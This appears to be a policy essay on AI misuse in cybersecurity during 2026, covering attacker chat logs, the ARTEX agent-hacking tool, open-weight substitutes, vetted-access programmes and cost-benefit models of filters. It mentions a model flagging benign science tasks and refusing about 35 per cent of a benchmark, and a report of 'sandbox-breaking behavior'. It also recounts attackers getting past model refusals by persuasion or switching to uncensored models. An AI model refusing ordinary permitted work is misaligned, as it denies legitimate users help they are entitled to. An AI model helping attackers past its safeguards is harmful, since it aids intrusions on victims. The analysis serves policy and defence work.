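Closing accounts works less well when attackers are using stolen ones. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes how criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole companies' API keys, the credentials that let a program use a hosted model, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key also cuts off its owner, at least until the owner gets a new one.

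### What attackers left in their logs

In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of prompt logs and other files that attackers had accidentally exposed online. Talos concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection". Most of the attackers got models to comply without sophisticated techniques.

Some refusals came too late. One person with little understanding of programming had a model build a tool for DDoS attacks. The model began to object as the real use became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic tool, and the person seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions to use it with. A Spanish-speaking attacker met a model's refusal earlier in the process, spent a long time trying to persuade it, and then switched to an uncensored model that did the work quickly. The attacker's AI agent then copied an app's database containing records of more than 1,300 users. The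 refusal delayed this attacker, as it had delayed Hugging Face, but did not prevent the theft.

Other refusals were more useful. The person with the DDoS tool had to argue with the model over repairs. In several conversations with apparent beginners, models required proof of permission before testing a company's systems. One model refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, although it accepted claims it could not check in other conversations with the same user. Talos does not give an overall refusal rate, so it is hard to know which of these outcomes was typical.

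Novices generally achieved little, but this is weak evidence that safeguards worked, because many of them failed even though the model helped them. One user had a model test about 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. Skilled attackers did much better, and some people with intermediate skills also did real damage. A French-speaking operator with modest programming skills used AI to build a system that collected data from 54 of the 9,180 computers on a list. Talos recovered no conversations from that case, so nobody knows whether a model refused any requests.

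In *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (Axios, 2026), Nick Biasini of Talos said he had hoped for more protection, but that models also have to support people who look for vulnerabilities for a living. The logs included one apparently legitimate researcher who had produced more than 40 documented findings within the rules of a company's reward programme. The model helped the researcher throughout. Stricter filters might have stopped some of the criminals but could easily have stopped this researcher too.

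Anthropic's September 2026 report offers more support for strict filters. It covers misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos, and says their safeguards greatly reduce what they can do for an attacker. The lack of cases fits that explanation, but Fable 5 was available for only about two months of the period, and Anthropic could report only the misuse it noticed. Fable's filters also blocked many defenders.

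### The ARTEX campaigns

ARTEX is a program that directs several AI agents through a penetration test, from the first scan of a target to the copying of its data. It has no AI model of its own and uses whichever one the user connects. Its developer published it free on GitHub on 26 July 2026 and said it was for learning, research and authorised testing, according to YAC News' *ARTEX AI hacking tool copies still circulate, FBI alert says* (2026).

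The FBI wrote in a 13 November alert, which JC Post reprinted as *FBI warning* (2026), that attackers were using it by August. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. Another group compromised a cloud backup service and tried to sign in to the accounts of more than 2,250 of its customers. Some intruders gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target.

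The security company CrowdStrike reported a third campaign in October, by a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) reports that the group targeted more than 200 organisations. CrowdStrike found extensive break-ins at the foreign ministries of two Latin American countries, but Bot Mutiny notes that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or a victim.

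In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026), the security engineer Julien Vehent writes that the attackers in South Korea relied mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, a mid-range open-weight model. He considers their choice of models the most important lesson for defenders. Providers had stopped many earlier campaigns by closing accounts, but Vehent calls this "a control that only exists while the attacker chooses to be a customer".

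The attackers still used hosted models, however. CrowdStrike found that the suspect in the South Korean attacks also used Claude Code, according to AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026). The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) reports that the suspect used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 as well. Vapor Panda combined DeepSeek with "another commercial LLM", according to CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026). The DeepSeek model is open-weight, but the company also sells access to its models over the internet. If the attackers used that service, DeepSeek could have seen their requests and closed their accounts.

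The attacks on South Korea did not require an especially capable model. According to Vehent, the attackers exploited services that returned other people's records to anyone who supplied the right identifier. Semgrep tested models on this kind of flaw, and the open-weight GLM-5.2 did slightly better than Claude Code. Limits on the best hosted models could therefore have done very little to hinder these attackers.

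Withdrawing ARTEX did not stop its spread either. The developer took it off GitHub on 8 October, but others had already copied it. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the withdrawal. Some belonged to researchers and professional testers. These users faced a new danger because one altered copy, downloaded about 9,000 times, contained a backdoor.

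The total damage from ARTEX is unknown. In a further notice in early December, the FBI widened its warning to similar tools but did not say how many attacks there had been. A series of American network failures in November coincided with the first alert, but officials did not link any of them to ARTEX, as Stanton (2026) reports in *What is ARTEX?*

### What providers lose when an attacker leaves

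An attacker who runs an open-weight model on their own machines avoids the provider's monitoring and has no account to close. Monitoring and account closure ended the 2025 espionage campaign. The only safeguard left is the model's trained refusals, which failed in that campaign and are weaker here because the attacker can choose a version without them.

Some attackers run open-weight models on computers they don't own, so someone else may be able to stop them. Vehent describes malware that the Russian group APT28 used against Ukraine in 2025, which got its instructions from an open-weight model through Hugging Face's online service. Hugging Face could in principle have cut it off. Google has also observed a China-linked attacker running open-weight models inside cloud systems it had broken into. In that case, the victim or its cloud company has to notice the intruder.

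Investigators can still learn about attackers who use their own models, but doing so depends more on luck. CrowdStrike recovered files from servers that the ARTEX attackers had left exposed. Anthropic, by contrast, could search the accounts involved in the 2025 campaign and work out which organisations to warn.

Filters that drive suspicious users away are a concern because the provider learns nothing more about those users once they leave. But a provider that keeps attackers as customers to watch them may help them break in. In the 2025 campaign, monitoring worked only after several organisations had lost data or control of their systems.

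### Whether open-weight models were good enough

Criminals' choices suggest that hosted models had advantages over models they could run themselves. In an earlier study, *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models*, Cisco Talos found that uncensored models often needed too much computing power to be practical, and that many models advertised to criminals were scams. Many criminals tried to misuse ordinary commercial models instead. Google found that Xanthorox, a service sold to criminals as an independent model, relied partly on commercial ones. Some of the attackers in the August 2026 logs appeared to be using stolen business accounts. Criminals would have less reason to steal or resell access if free downloads worked just as well, though a stolen account also saves them the cost of running a model.

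This advantage was shrinking by the summer of 2026. In *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (Axios, 2026), researchers said that restricted access and high costs had discouraged criminals from using AI, but that both barriers were starting to fall as open-weight models improved. The South Korean security company Genians found signs that the North Korean group Kimsuky was using or trying out models on its own computers, along with signs of Cursor, a commercial coding tool. This group too seems to have used whatever suited the task.

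No published study measures the gap between hosted and open-weight models in real attacks. The closest evidence comes from tests, such as an independent evaluation, described by Lawfare, of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model released in January 2026, about two months after Anthropic's Opus 4.5. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but worse at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. That difference would have mattered to an attacker who needed a new flaw, but perhaps not to one trying known weaknesses on hundreds of websites.

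ARTEX could allow a better comparison, because attackers can run the same program with different models. Researchers who recover its transcripts could check how often each model succeeded. They would have to account for attackers giving harder targets to the better model.

### Attackers missing from the evidence

Talos studied only people whose mistakes had exposed their files, so we can't use its logs to estimate what share of attackers the safeguards stopped. More careful attackers are probably missing, and so are people who gave up early. Suppose 1,000 people ask a hosted model to help with an attack, 900 give up after a refusal and 100 get through. Investigators who later find files from ten of those 100 will see ten cases in which safeguards failed, even though the safeguards stopped 90 per cent of the people who tried.

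Talos collected many of its logs from computers running coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, which normally connect to hosted models, so it is unsurprising that most of the attackers it found used hosted models. An attacker with a private model and different software would have been less likely to appear in the study.

Providers' reports have the opposite bias. The 832 account holders Anthropic analysed were all people it had caught. The number it missed is unknown, as is the number who returned under another name. Anthropic also says its September report covers notable cases, not typical misuse. This may help explain why it concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers, whereas Talos found that skill still largely determined what people achieved.

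All of these companies have a commercial interest in what they report. Anthropic looks responsible when it catches attackers, and Cisco and CrowdStrike sell protection to organisations that no longer trust AI providers to catch attackers. Independent figures would help, but Bengio and colleagues also had to rely on AI companies' analyses for much of their evidence of real attacks.

The case for monitoring and closing accounts is stronger than the case for refusals, because Anthropic detected and interrupted an attack campaign. The benefit of refusals depends largely on how many people gave up, which nobody has counted.

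## Vetted access and narrower filters, 2026

Hugging Face's team and the attackers in the Talos logs sent hosted models similar material, and a filter that processes only the text often can't distinguish such users. In 2026 the leading AI companies tried to fix this by checking who some of their users were and restricting them less, and by making the filters for everyone else more precise.

In July, Anthropic explained how Fable 5's classifiers sort security requests. They block work such as building ransomware, because it helps attackers far more than defenders. Anthropic calls penetration testing and exploit development "high-risk dual use", since they can be legitimate or criminal depending on who does them and with whose permission. It planned to block this work until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors". Identity checks can help with that. But Anthropic never meant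 to block debugging or log analysis, and a more precise filter would fix those errors better than identity checks would.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic's original Cyber Verification Program loosened the filters on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security teams, while Project Glasswing gave selected organisations access to Mythos. In October the company merged the two, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). By early December every tier of the new programme included Mythos 5.2. The help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), sets these conditions:

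| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development, building attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most dangerous techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
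| User limit | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, access keys replaced at least weekly | Phishing-resistant login, weekly keys, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

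For Defense Access, individuals show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations also give their legal name, address and registration number. Everyone describes the security work they do.

Red Team Access requires outside evidence. A testing firm can qualify with one piece of evidence in its own name, such as recent credit for finding a published flaw or a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without such evidence needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A company's in-house team must document the company's security programme and the team's own skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

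Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Applicants must show that they have permission to test them and explain which work they cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic and the US government review each application together, though the government's exact powers in the process are unclear. Running a power station is not enough to qualify, because Anthropic expects most infrastructure operators to use Defense Access. Existing Glasswing members moved into the top tier without a new review for current models.

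In every tier, Anthropic bans mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent. Even an approved tester apparently can't use Claude to flood a client's website with traffic to see whether it stays online. Anthropic warns on its help page that the filters may still block some permitted work.

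The Defense tier covers incident response and malware analysis, which Fable 5's filters were never meant to block. Because the filters are imprecise, some defenders have to prove who they are to get help with work that Anthropic considers harmless.

### Why approved users face so many conditions

The rules on logins and keys probably exist because an approved account is valuable to a thief. In the ShinyHunters case, criminals used one company's stolen key for about three weeks. A key that expires after seven days would have cut that to a week at most, unless the thieves could also get its replacement. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. It will also require phishing-resistant login, such as a physical security key that will not work on a fake website.

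Anthropic requires data retention so that it can look for misuse after approving a user. Vetting shows who someone is when they apply, but it cannot rule out a dishonest employee or a later theft. Retention also lets Anthropic staff review cases that automatic checks flag.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists several reasons for turning organisations down, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or force an organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns are reasonable, but they mean Anthropic can refuse some honest defenders because of the country they work in or their clients.

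### OpenAI's and Google's programmes

OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026, with automated identity checks for individuals, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. In August, it split access into Blue and Red tiers under Daybreak, its range of security products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*.

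OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) demonstrates how much access levels can matter. A user asked for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused or offered safer alternatives, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, it built a vulnerable test server and an exploit for it. The user then asked to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for specialised work, wrote a program to do it and tried it on the test server.

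The request contained no proof that the user owned the website. A provider that vets the organisation instead of checking each target has to trust approved users not to attack someone else. OpenAI said it would still block approved users from activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Defense, Red Team, Specialized | Blue, Red, and a separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
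| Individuals | Defense only | Blue only |
| Fewer refusals on the newest models | In every tier | Generally in Red only |
| Data retention | Required, with some exemptions | Handled separately from approval |
| Work for customers | Needs separate approval | Not allowed, except through a partner programme |

The biggest difference for individuals is which models they can use. OpenAI gives Blue users fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone except organisations with Red. Anthropic lets approved independent researchers use Mythos 5.2, but only for defensive work. GPT-6 Cyber, introduced in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* on 5 November, is available only to Red organisations that get a further approval and pass a check of their security set-up.

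OpenAI reviews applications itself and doesn't promise a decision time on its trusted-access page. A contract with the company doesn't guarantee approval. Since May OpenAI has also required phishing-resistant login from organisations with trusted access, and since June from individuals who use its most permissive models.

Google opened its Fairwind Program on 2 September with a new model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber. The Hacker News' *Google, Anthropic, and OpenAI Unveil Cyber AI Models, Safeguards, and Access Programs* (2026) reports that the programme had more than 650 partners and gave priority to defenders such as governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies. The article does not mention tiers, review times, data rules or a route for individuals. As described there, Fairwind looks more like Glasswing than a programme open to any professional who can pass a check.

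To limit the danger further, Google prioritized teaching Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber to fix flaws over teaching it other skills, such as exploiting them. If that worked, a stolen account would be less useful to an attacker, but the model would probably also be less useful to penetration testers.

### Who has to wait and who is left out

Anthropic charges nothing for its programme but does not offer it on the Free plan. This matters little to a professional with a paid account, but more to students and to volunteers who maintain open-source software. In August Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. This money could help defenders who cannot afford the tools, but they still have to pass the checks.

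Individuals who do offensive testing have a harder time getting access. Bug bounty hunters often need to prove that a flaw is exploitable, and many work alone. Anthropic gives them Defense Access, which covers checking that a flaw is real but not penetration testing or exploit development. OpenAI limits them to Blue access. A lone tester with a registered business might qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if the business has recently been credited with finding a published flaw, but not through the route that requires two certified testers. OpenAI says some individuals have Red access as an exception, but nobody can apply for one.

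Some firms cannot let a provider keep their data because of client contracts, privacy law or the sensitivity of the material. Anthropic gives them access only if they already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos. It is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control, but this was not yet generally available in early December. OpenAI already has a similar system, Private Safety Processing, and requires it for GPT-6 Cyber projects with no data retention. In April, OpenAI had warned that its more permissive models might not be available without data retention, especially through other companies' platforms, where it has less information about the user and the purpose of the request.

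The rules work worst for a defender who needs access during an attack. Suppose a company discovers an intruder and applies for Defense Access that evening. If Anthropic meets its target, the company gets an answer two days later. On most business accounts, an administrator then has to turn on the access, and customers who get Mythos through a cloud provider wait about five more business days. An outside response firm also needs approval for client work, which takes about another week, and it can request that approval only after joining the programme. By comparison, Hugging Face finished its log analysis within roughly three days.

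A faster emergency route would be risky, because attackers could also claim to be in the middle of an incident. Defenders can avoid needing one by applying in advance, and response firms have good reason to. A small business with no security staff will probably not think to apply until after a break-in. Its best chance of getting prompt help from a restricted model is to hire a firm that already has approval.

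The programmes do work for some individuals. Sebastian van de Meer, a German security blogger, applied for the earlier version of Anthropic's programme in September after being blocked in Claude Code. *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026) describes an identity check, a form about the work and a request for public evidence, which the blog and public profiles satisfied. Van de Meer thought the restrictions were right and would have worried more without them. The engineer behind techtipsy faced similar demands two months later and refused to apply. People who don't mind showing an identity document may find vetting a small chore, but others will leave because of it.

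### Sending a blocked request to a weaker model

Users without special access may still get an answer after a block. When Fable 5.2's classifier flags a request, Anthropic sends it to the older Opus 4.8 if it concerns security and to Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Opus has its own safeguards and can also refuse the request. On the chat service, the conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Fable may be blocked again if the flagged text is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing the message before switching.

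Anthropic uses the same method for Opus 5 and 5.5. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company made the safeguards stricter to match the models' greater abilities. An older model gives an attacker less new help, so the provider can let it answer more. A user the filter wrongly flags gets a weaker answer instead of none.

Falling back to Opus 4.8 can let a lot of legitimate work continue. Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking puzzles that Kassianik and colleagues used, while Opus 4.8 refused only five. Anyone practising on those puzzles would have been far better off with the fallback than with a refusal.

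The drawback is lower quality on difficult tasks. Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 publicly known flaws. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 per cent of them and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards off, found 81.3 per cent. That is a difference of about 150 flaws. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5 and would probably miss more.

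Users may not understand why a switch happened. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and web pages, so the trigger may be something the user never typed. Van de Meer was not doing offensive work when Opus 5.5 stopped and Opus 4.8 took over. Claude Code shows a notice when it switches models, and users can choose to have the conversation pause instead.

A switch to a weaker model is easier to miss when software runs the model automatically. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. The model flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and moved to Opus 4.8 partway through. A separate log entry, not the answer, recorded the switch. If the same thing happened during an automated code scan, a company might attribute a "no flaws found" result to Fable 5 when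 Opus 4.8 had produced it.

### Fewer blocks from Fable 5.2

Anthropic also made Fable block fewer requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Fable 5.1, launched in September, made 85 per cent fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and some users could expect about 60 per cent fewer on cybersecurity per session. Anthropic also began allowing Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities, but still sent Opus any requests for penetration testing, exploit generation or scanning finished programs without their source code.

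In early tests of Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic recorded about 55 per cent fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60 per cent and biology blocks by about 40 per cent. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

These figures give a rough idea of what Fable 5.1 had been blocking. If all its blocks concerned cybersecurity or biology, and x is the share that concerned cybersecurity, then

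0.60x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.55

so x = 0.75. Out of every 100 blocks by Fable 5.1, about 75 would have been for cybersecurity and 25 for biology. With Fable 5.2 these would fall to 30 and 15. The published percentages are rounded, so the real split could be somewhat different.

The most important missing figure is how many of the blocks were mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 of every 100 cybersecurity blocks by Fable 5.1 were mistaken and 30 stopped something harmful, and that Fable 5.2 blocks 40 of the same requests. If Anthropic removed only mistaken blocks, 10 of them would remain and the filter would still stop all 30 harmful requests. If it reduced both kinds of block by the same proportion, 28 mistaken blocks would remain and 18 harmful requests would get through. Either change would be reported as 60 per cent fewer blocks.

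Anthropic's statement about robustness supports the first possibility. If the new filter stops every harmful request that the old one stopped, then the blocks that disappeared, at least 60 per cent of Fable 5.1's cybersecurity blocks, had protected nobody. Some of these would have been deliberate, since Anthropic knowingly blocks low-risk requests as a safety margin. But "robust" may mean only that the filter resists jailbreaks, in which case this conclusion does not follow.

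The percentages also do not show how common blocks are. A fall from ten blocks per hundred requests to four would still leave a serious nuisance, but a fall from ten per million to four would hardly matter. Defenders most need to know what share of legitimate security requests Fable 5.2 still blocks, and the percentages do not show that either. If Anthropic compared different periods instead of running both filters on the same requests, some of the fall could reflect security teams leaving for Mythos, which many could do after October.

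### "Most cyber work" and a user's own code

Anthropic's descriptions of the limits on its public models are hard to reconcile. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) states that these models have conservative safeguards that "block most cyber work". Yet the October help page said that all users could look for vulnerabilities in their own source code, review code for security, fix known problems and sort security alerts, which is most of the security work that many developers ever do.

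Both statements can be true if "cyber work" means what specialists do, such as penetration testing and exploit development. But a developer can't easily tell where Anthropic draws the line. By December the help page still listed code review, fixing known issues and sorting alerts as work that needs no special access, but no longer mentioned finding vulnerabilities in one's own code. Anthropic's usage policy still allowed this, so the company may only have shortened the list.

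A developer the filter still blocks, like the techtipsy engineer, can apply for Defense Access, but must prove their identity to do something the October page said everyone could do.

Customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without joining the verification programme. Claude Security scans code for flaws and tracks whether anyone has fixed them. A tool with such a narrow purpose is probably harder to misuse than a model that takes any instruction. Because this route requires an Enterprise plan, it does not help a developer working alone.

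## Estimating the net effect before restricting

Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1 did. Whether that makes people safer depends on who was sending the blocked requests, where those users went next and what they would have done with an answer. A provider or a government can roughly estimate all three before introducing a restriction.

### The formula

For a filter on an AI model, the harm prevented is

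attackers' requests × share blocked × (1 − share who switch × quality of the substitute) × harm per request.

The part in brackets accounts for substitution. If 60 per cent of blocked attackers switch to a tool that is 90 per cent as good, blocked attackers as a group recover 0.6 × 0.9 = 54 per cent of what they lost to the filter, leaving a net loss of 46 per cent.

The protection loss has the same form, with the benefit of a defender's request in place of the harm:

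defenders' requests × share blocked × (1 − share who switch × quality of the substitute) × benefit per request.

The net effect of a restriction is the harm it prevents, minus the protection legitimate users lose, minus any new harm from people moving to tools with fewer protections.

The share of legitimate requests counted as blocked should include only those that never get a proper answer. A developer who rewords a question and succeeds on the second attempt loses a minute but still gets most of the benefit.

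How well a substitute model works depends on the task. GLM-5.2 was good enough to analyse Hugging Face's logs, but that is weak evidence about how well it finds unknown flaws. Commey cites tests by Britain's AI Security Institute for a rough overall figure. In July 2026 the leading open-weight models did about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months.

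The harm per request is an average over all of attackers' requests, most of which lead to no harm. One way to estimate it is to start from particular kinds of attack. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as ransomware against a small company. It first estimates the risk if the attackers had no help from AI, then how much risk their full use of AI would add. One provider's filter can prevent only part of that added risk, because the attackers can use other models.

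### An invented example

Suppose a hosted model receives 9,900 security requests from defenders and 100 from attackers (all figures in this example are invented). A filter blocks 30 per cent of the defenders' requests and 80 per cent of the attackers'. Half of the blocked defenders and 60 per cent of the blocked attackers switch to a substitute that is 90 per cent as good.

- **Defenders:** 9,900 × 0.30 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.90) = 1,633.5
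- **Attackers:** 100 × 0.80 × (1 − 0.60 × 0.90) = 36.8

The filter deprives defenders of the equivalent of 1,633.5 answered requests and attackers of the equivalent of 36.8, a ratio of 44.4. It therefore does more good than harm only if answering an attacker's request does over 44 times as much harm as answering a defender's request does good.

That is often plausible. If a defender's request saves $50 of work, the average attacker's request has to do about $2,200 of harm. It would do that much if one attacker request in every thousand led to a $2.2 million break-in that would not otherwise have happened. The average would probably be much lower for people who want to knock a classmate offline for an hour.

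Changing one assumption at a time can move the break-even ratio a long way:

| Change to the example | Defender requests lost | Attacker requests prevented | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1,633.5 | 36.8 | 44 |
| 95% of blocked attackers switch | 1,633.5 | 11.6 | 141 |
| The filter blocks 12% of defenders | 653.4 | 36.8 | 18 |
| Attackers send 1 request in 20 | 1,567.5 | 184.0 | 8.5 |
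| Attackers send 1 request in 1,000 | 1,648.4 | 3.7 | 448 |

The mix of users matters most, and it differs between services. A filter that is worthwhile on an anonymous free service, where attackers may be fairly common, could do more harm than good on a service for vetted hospitals. The provider has little control over how many attackers switch, and nobody has good figures for this. But the provider can block a smaller share of defenders by using a more precise filter or vetted access, which lowers the ratio from 44 to 18 in the example.

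The table leaves out the new harm. Suppose the provider's monitoring would have cut the harm from an attacker's request by a fifth. A substitute that is 90 per cent as good but has no monitoring then does 0.9 / 0.8 = 112.5 per cent of the hosted model's harm. For the 48 attacker requests that move, the increase from 90 to 112.5 per cent adds the equivalent of 10.8 requests. The filter then prevents the equivalent of 26 requests instead of 36.8, and the break-even ratio rises to 63.

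If 95 per cent of attackers switch, the new harm is 17.1, more than the 11.6 the filter prevents, so the filter would make attacks worse even if it never blocked a defender. The provider would then do better to answer requests and monitor them, if its monitoring is as effective as assumed.

Most of the inputs are guesses, so it makes sense to try a low and a high value for each. A filter that has a net benefit at a ratio of 141 also has one at 44, so it can be adopted without knowing exactly how many attackers switch. If the answer changes within the range, the decision-maker at least knows which input to measure.

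The formula also treats requests as separate, although an attack usually takes many of them. A filter that blocks one essential step can stop a whole attack and so be more valuable than the count indicates, while blocking an optional step may achieve nothing.

### A model of withholding

A laboratory that withholds a model denies access to nearly everyone, whereas a filter blocks only some requests. The important question is how long the laboratory withholds it. Commey models this case by comparing four policies: controlled access through the provider, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, immediate release of open weights with default safeguards, and immediate release with minimal restrictions.

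The comparison rests on four main assumptions:

- The laboratory sticks to the policy and dates it announces.
- Attackers and defenders find substitutes independently of each other, at rates that stay constant.
- A group either has an adequate substitute or has none.
- Society's welfare is the sum of benefits minus harms over time, with later years counting for less, minus a one-time cost for losses that nobody can reverse.

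The events of 2026 don't fit the second and third assumptions well. When Zhipu released GLM-5.2, attackers and defenders got the same substitute on the same day, and it was adequate for some tasks and perhaps not for others. Commey acknowledges that both assumptions are simplifications.

The welfare of a policy r is

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b(t) − H(t)] dt − I,

where b is the yearly flow of general benefits, such as privacy and competition, H is the yearly harm, I is the one-time irreversible cost and ρ is the discount rate. Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so a benefit a year away counts for about 70 per cent of the same benefit today.

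The harm H consists of misuse by opportunists and a second part that depends on the gap between what sophisticated attackers and defenders can do. The gap widens when attackers get the capability and narrows when defenders do, especially if the defenders are spread across many organisations. In the full model, the wider the gap already is, the more damage a further increase does.

With Commey's baseline values, the highest-scoring policy is to give selected defenders the model 1.72 years before everyone else. It scores −1.067, compared with −1.112 for immediate release with safeguards, −1.459 for controlled access and −1.955 for minimally restricted release. The units have no natural meaning, and the first two scores are too close to support a firm preference.

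Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Safeguarded release came out best in 43.6 per cent of them, the defender-first period in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent and minimal restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best in 7.7 per cent of combinations with a narrower range of values and in 32.3 per cent with a wider range.

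The model is more useful for showing which assumptions the case for release depends on. That case is always stronger when sophisticated attackers can find a substitute faster, because withholding then denies them less. But if opportunists would do enough damage, or the irreversible harm would be great enough, withholding is still better no matter how fast sophisticated attackers find a substitute.

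### When removable safeguards are worth having

A skilled user can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, and people sometimes conclude that the safeguards are pointless. Commey accepts that they do nothing against sophisticated attackers. In a simplified version of the model, they are still worth including if

(δm − βfd + b₁ − b₂) / ρ + I₂ − I₁ > 0.

Here m is the yearly harm from opportunists, and δ is the share of it that safeguards deter. What defenders can do with the model is d, f is the fraction of it they lose to unnecessary refusals, and β converts that loss into harm. The general benefits and irreversible harms are b₁ and I₁ for the release with safeguards, and b₂ and I₂ for the one without.

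Commey's baseline values illustrate the condition. Safeguards deter 0.62 × 0.62 = 0.384 units of misuse a year. Defenders lose 0.13 × 1.5 = 0.195 to friction if β is 1, and the general benefits fall by 0.06. The net gain is 0.129 a year, or 0.37 after dividing by ρ. Releasing with safeguards also lowers the irreversible cost by 0.14, which brings the total gain to about 0.51, so the safeguards are worthwhile.

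The restrictions stop being worthwhile if they deter less than about a third of opportunistic misuse, or if β rises above about 1.9. The first threshold concerns the share of casual users who give up. Anthropic's researchers got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in most attempts, but they were skilled and persistent, so their success rate doesn't measure that share.

### The chance that a head start protects anyone

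Giving defenders a model early helps only if they turn it into working protection in time. Commey calculates the chance that they finish before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let μ be the rate at which defenders deploy protection, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and T the length of the head start in years. The chance that defenders finish around time t is μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have nothing by then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up over the whole period gives

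P = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)T)).

In Commey's example, the head start lasts one year. μ is 0.5, so defenders need two years on average to deploy protection, and λ is 4, so attackers need an average of three months to find a substitute. The defenders' chance of being protected in time is 0.5 / 4.5 × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11 per cent.

A longer head start would hardly help these defenders. Even if the laboratory never released the model, their chance of success could not exceed one in nine, because attackers would usually find a substitute first. Speeding up repairs would help much more. With the baseline rates of 2.5 for defenders and 0.95 for attackers, the same one-year head start gives defenders about a 70 per cent chance of success.

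For a programme like Glasswing, μ should therefore measure the whole process from access to an installed fix. The two-week average for repairing a serious flaw presumably covers only the flaws that maintainers did repair. By May, those were a small share of the flaws reported to them, so using that average would make μ look misleadingly high.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) view head starts more favourably in *The Oracle's Gambit*. They model a race over each flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and wait for users to install it, while the attacker only has to find the flaw and build an exploit. An attacker can also study a new patch to work out what it fixes, then attack people who have not installed it.

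If attackers and defenders get a better model at the same time, attackers still have the shorter path, and defenders can end up worse off. Withholding the model from both gives defenders no advantage either. In the results, early access for defenders beats both options, even when the assumed abilities of each side vary.

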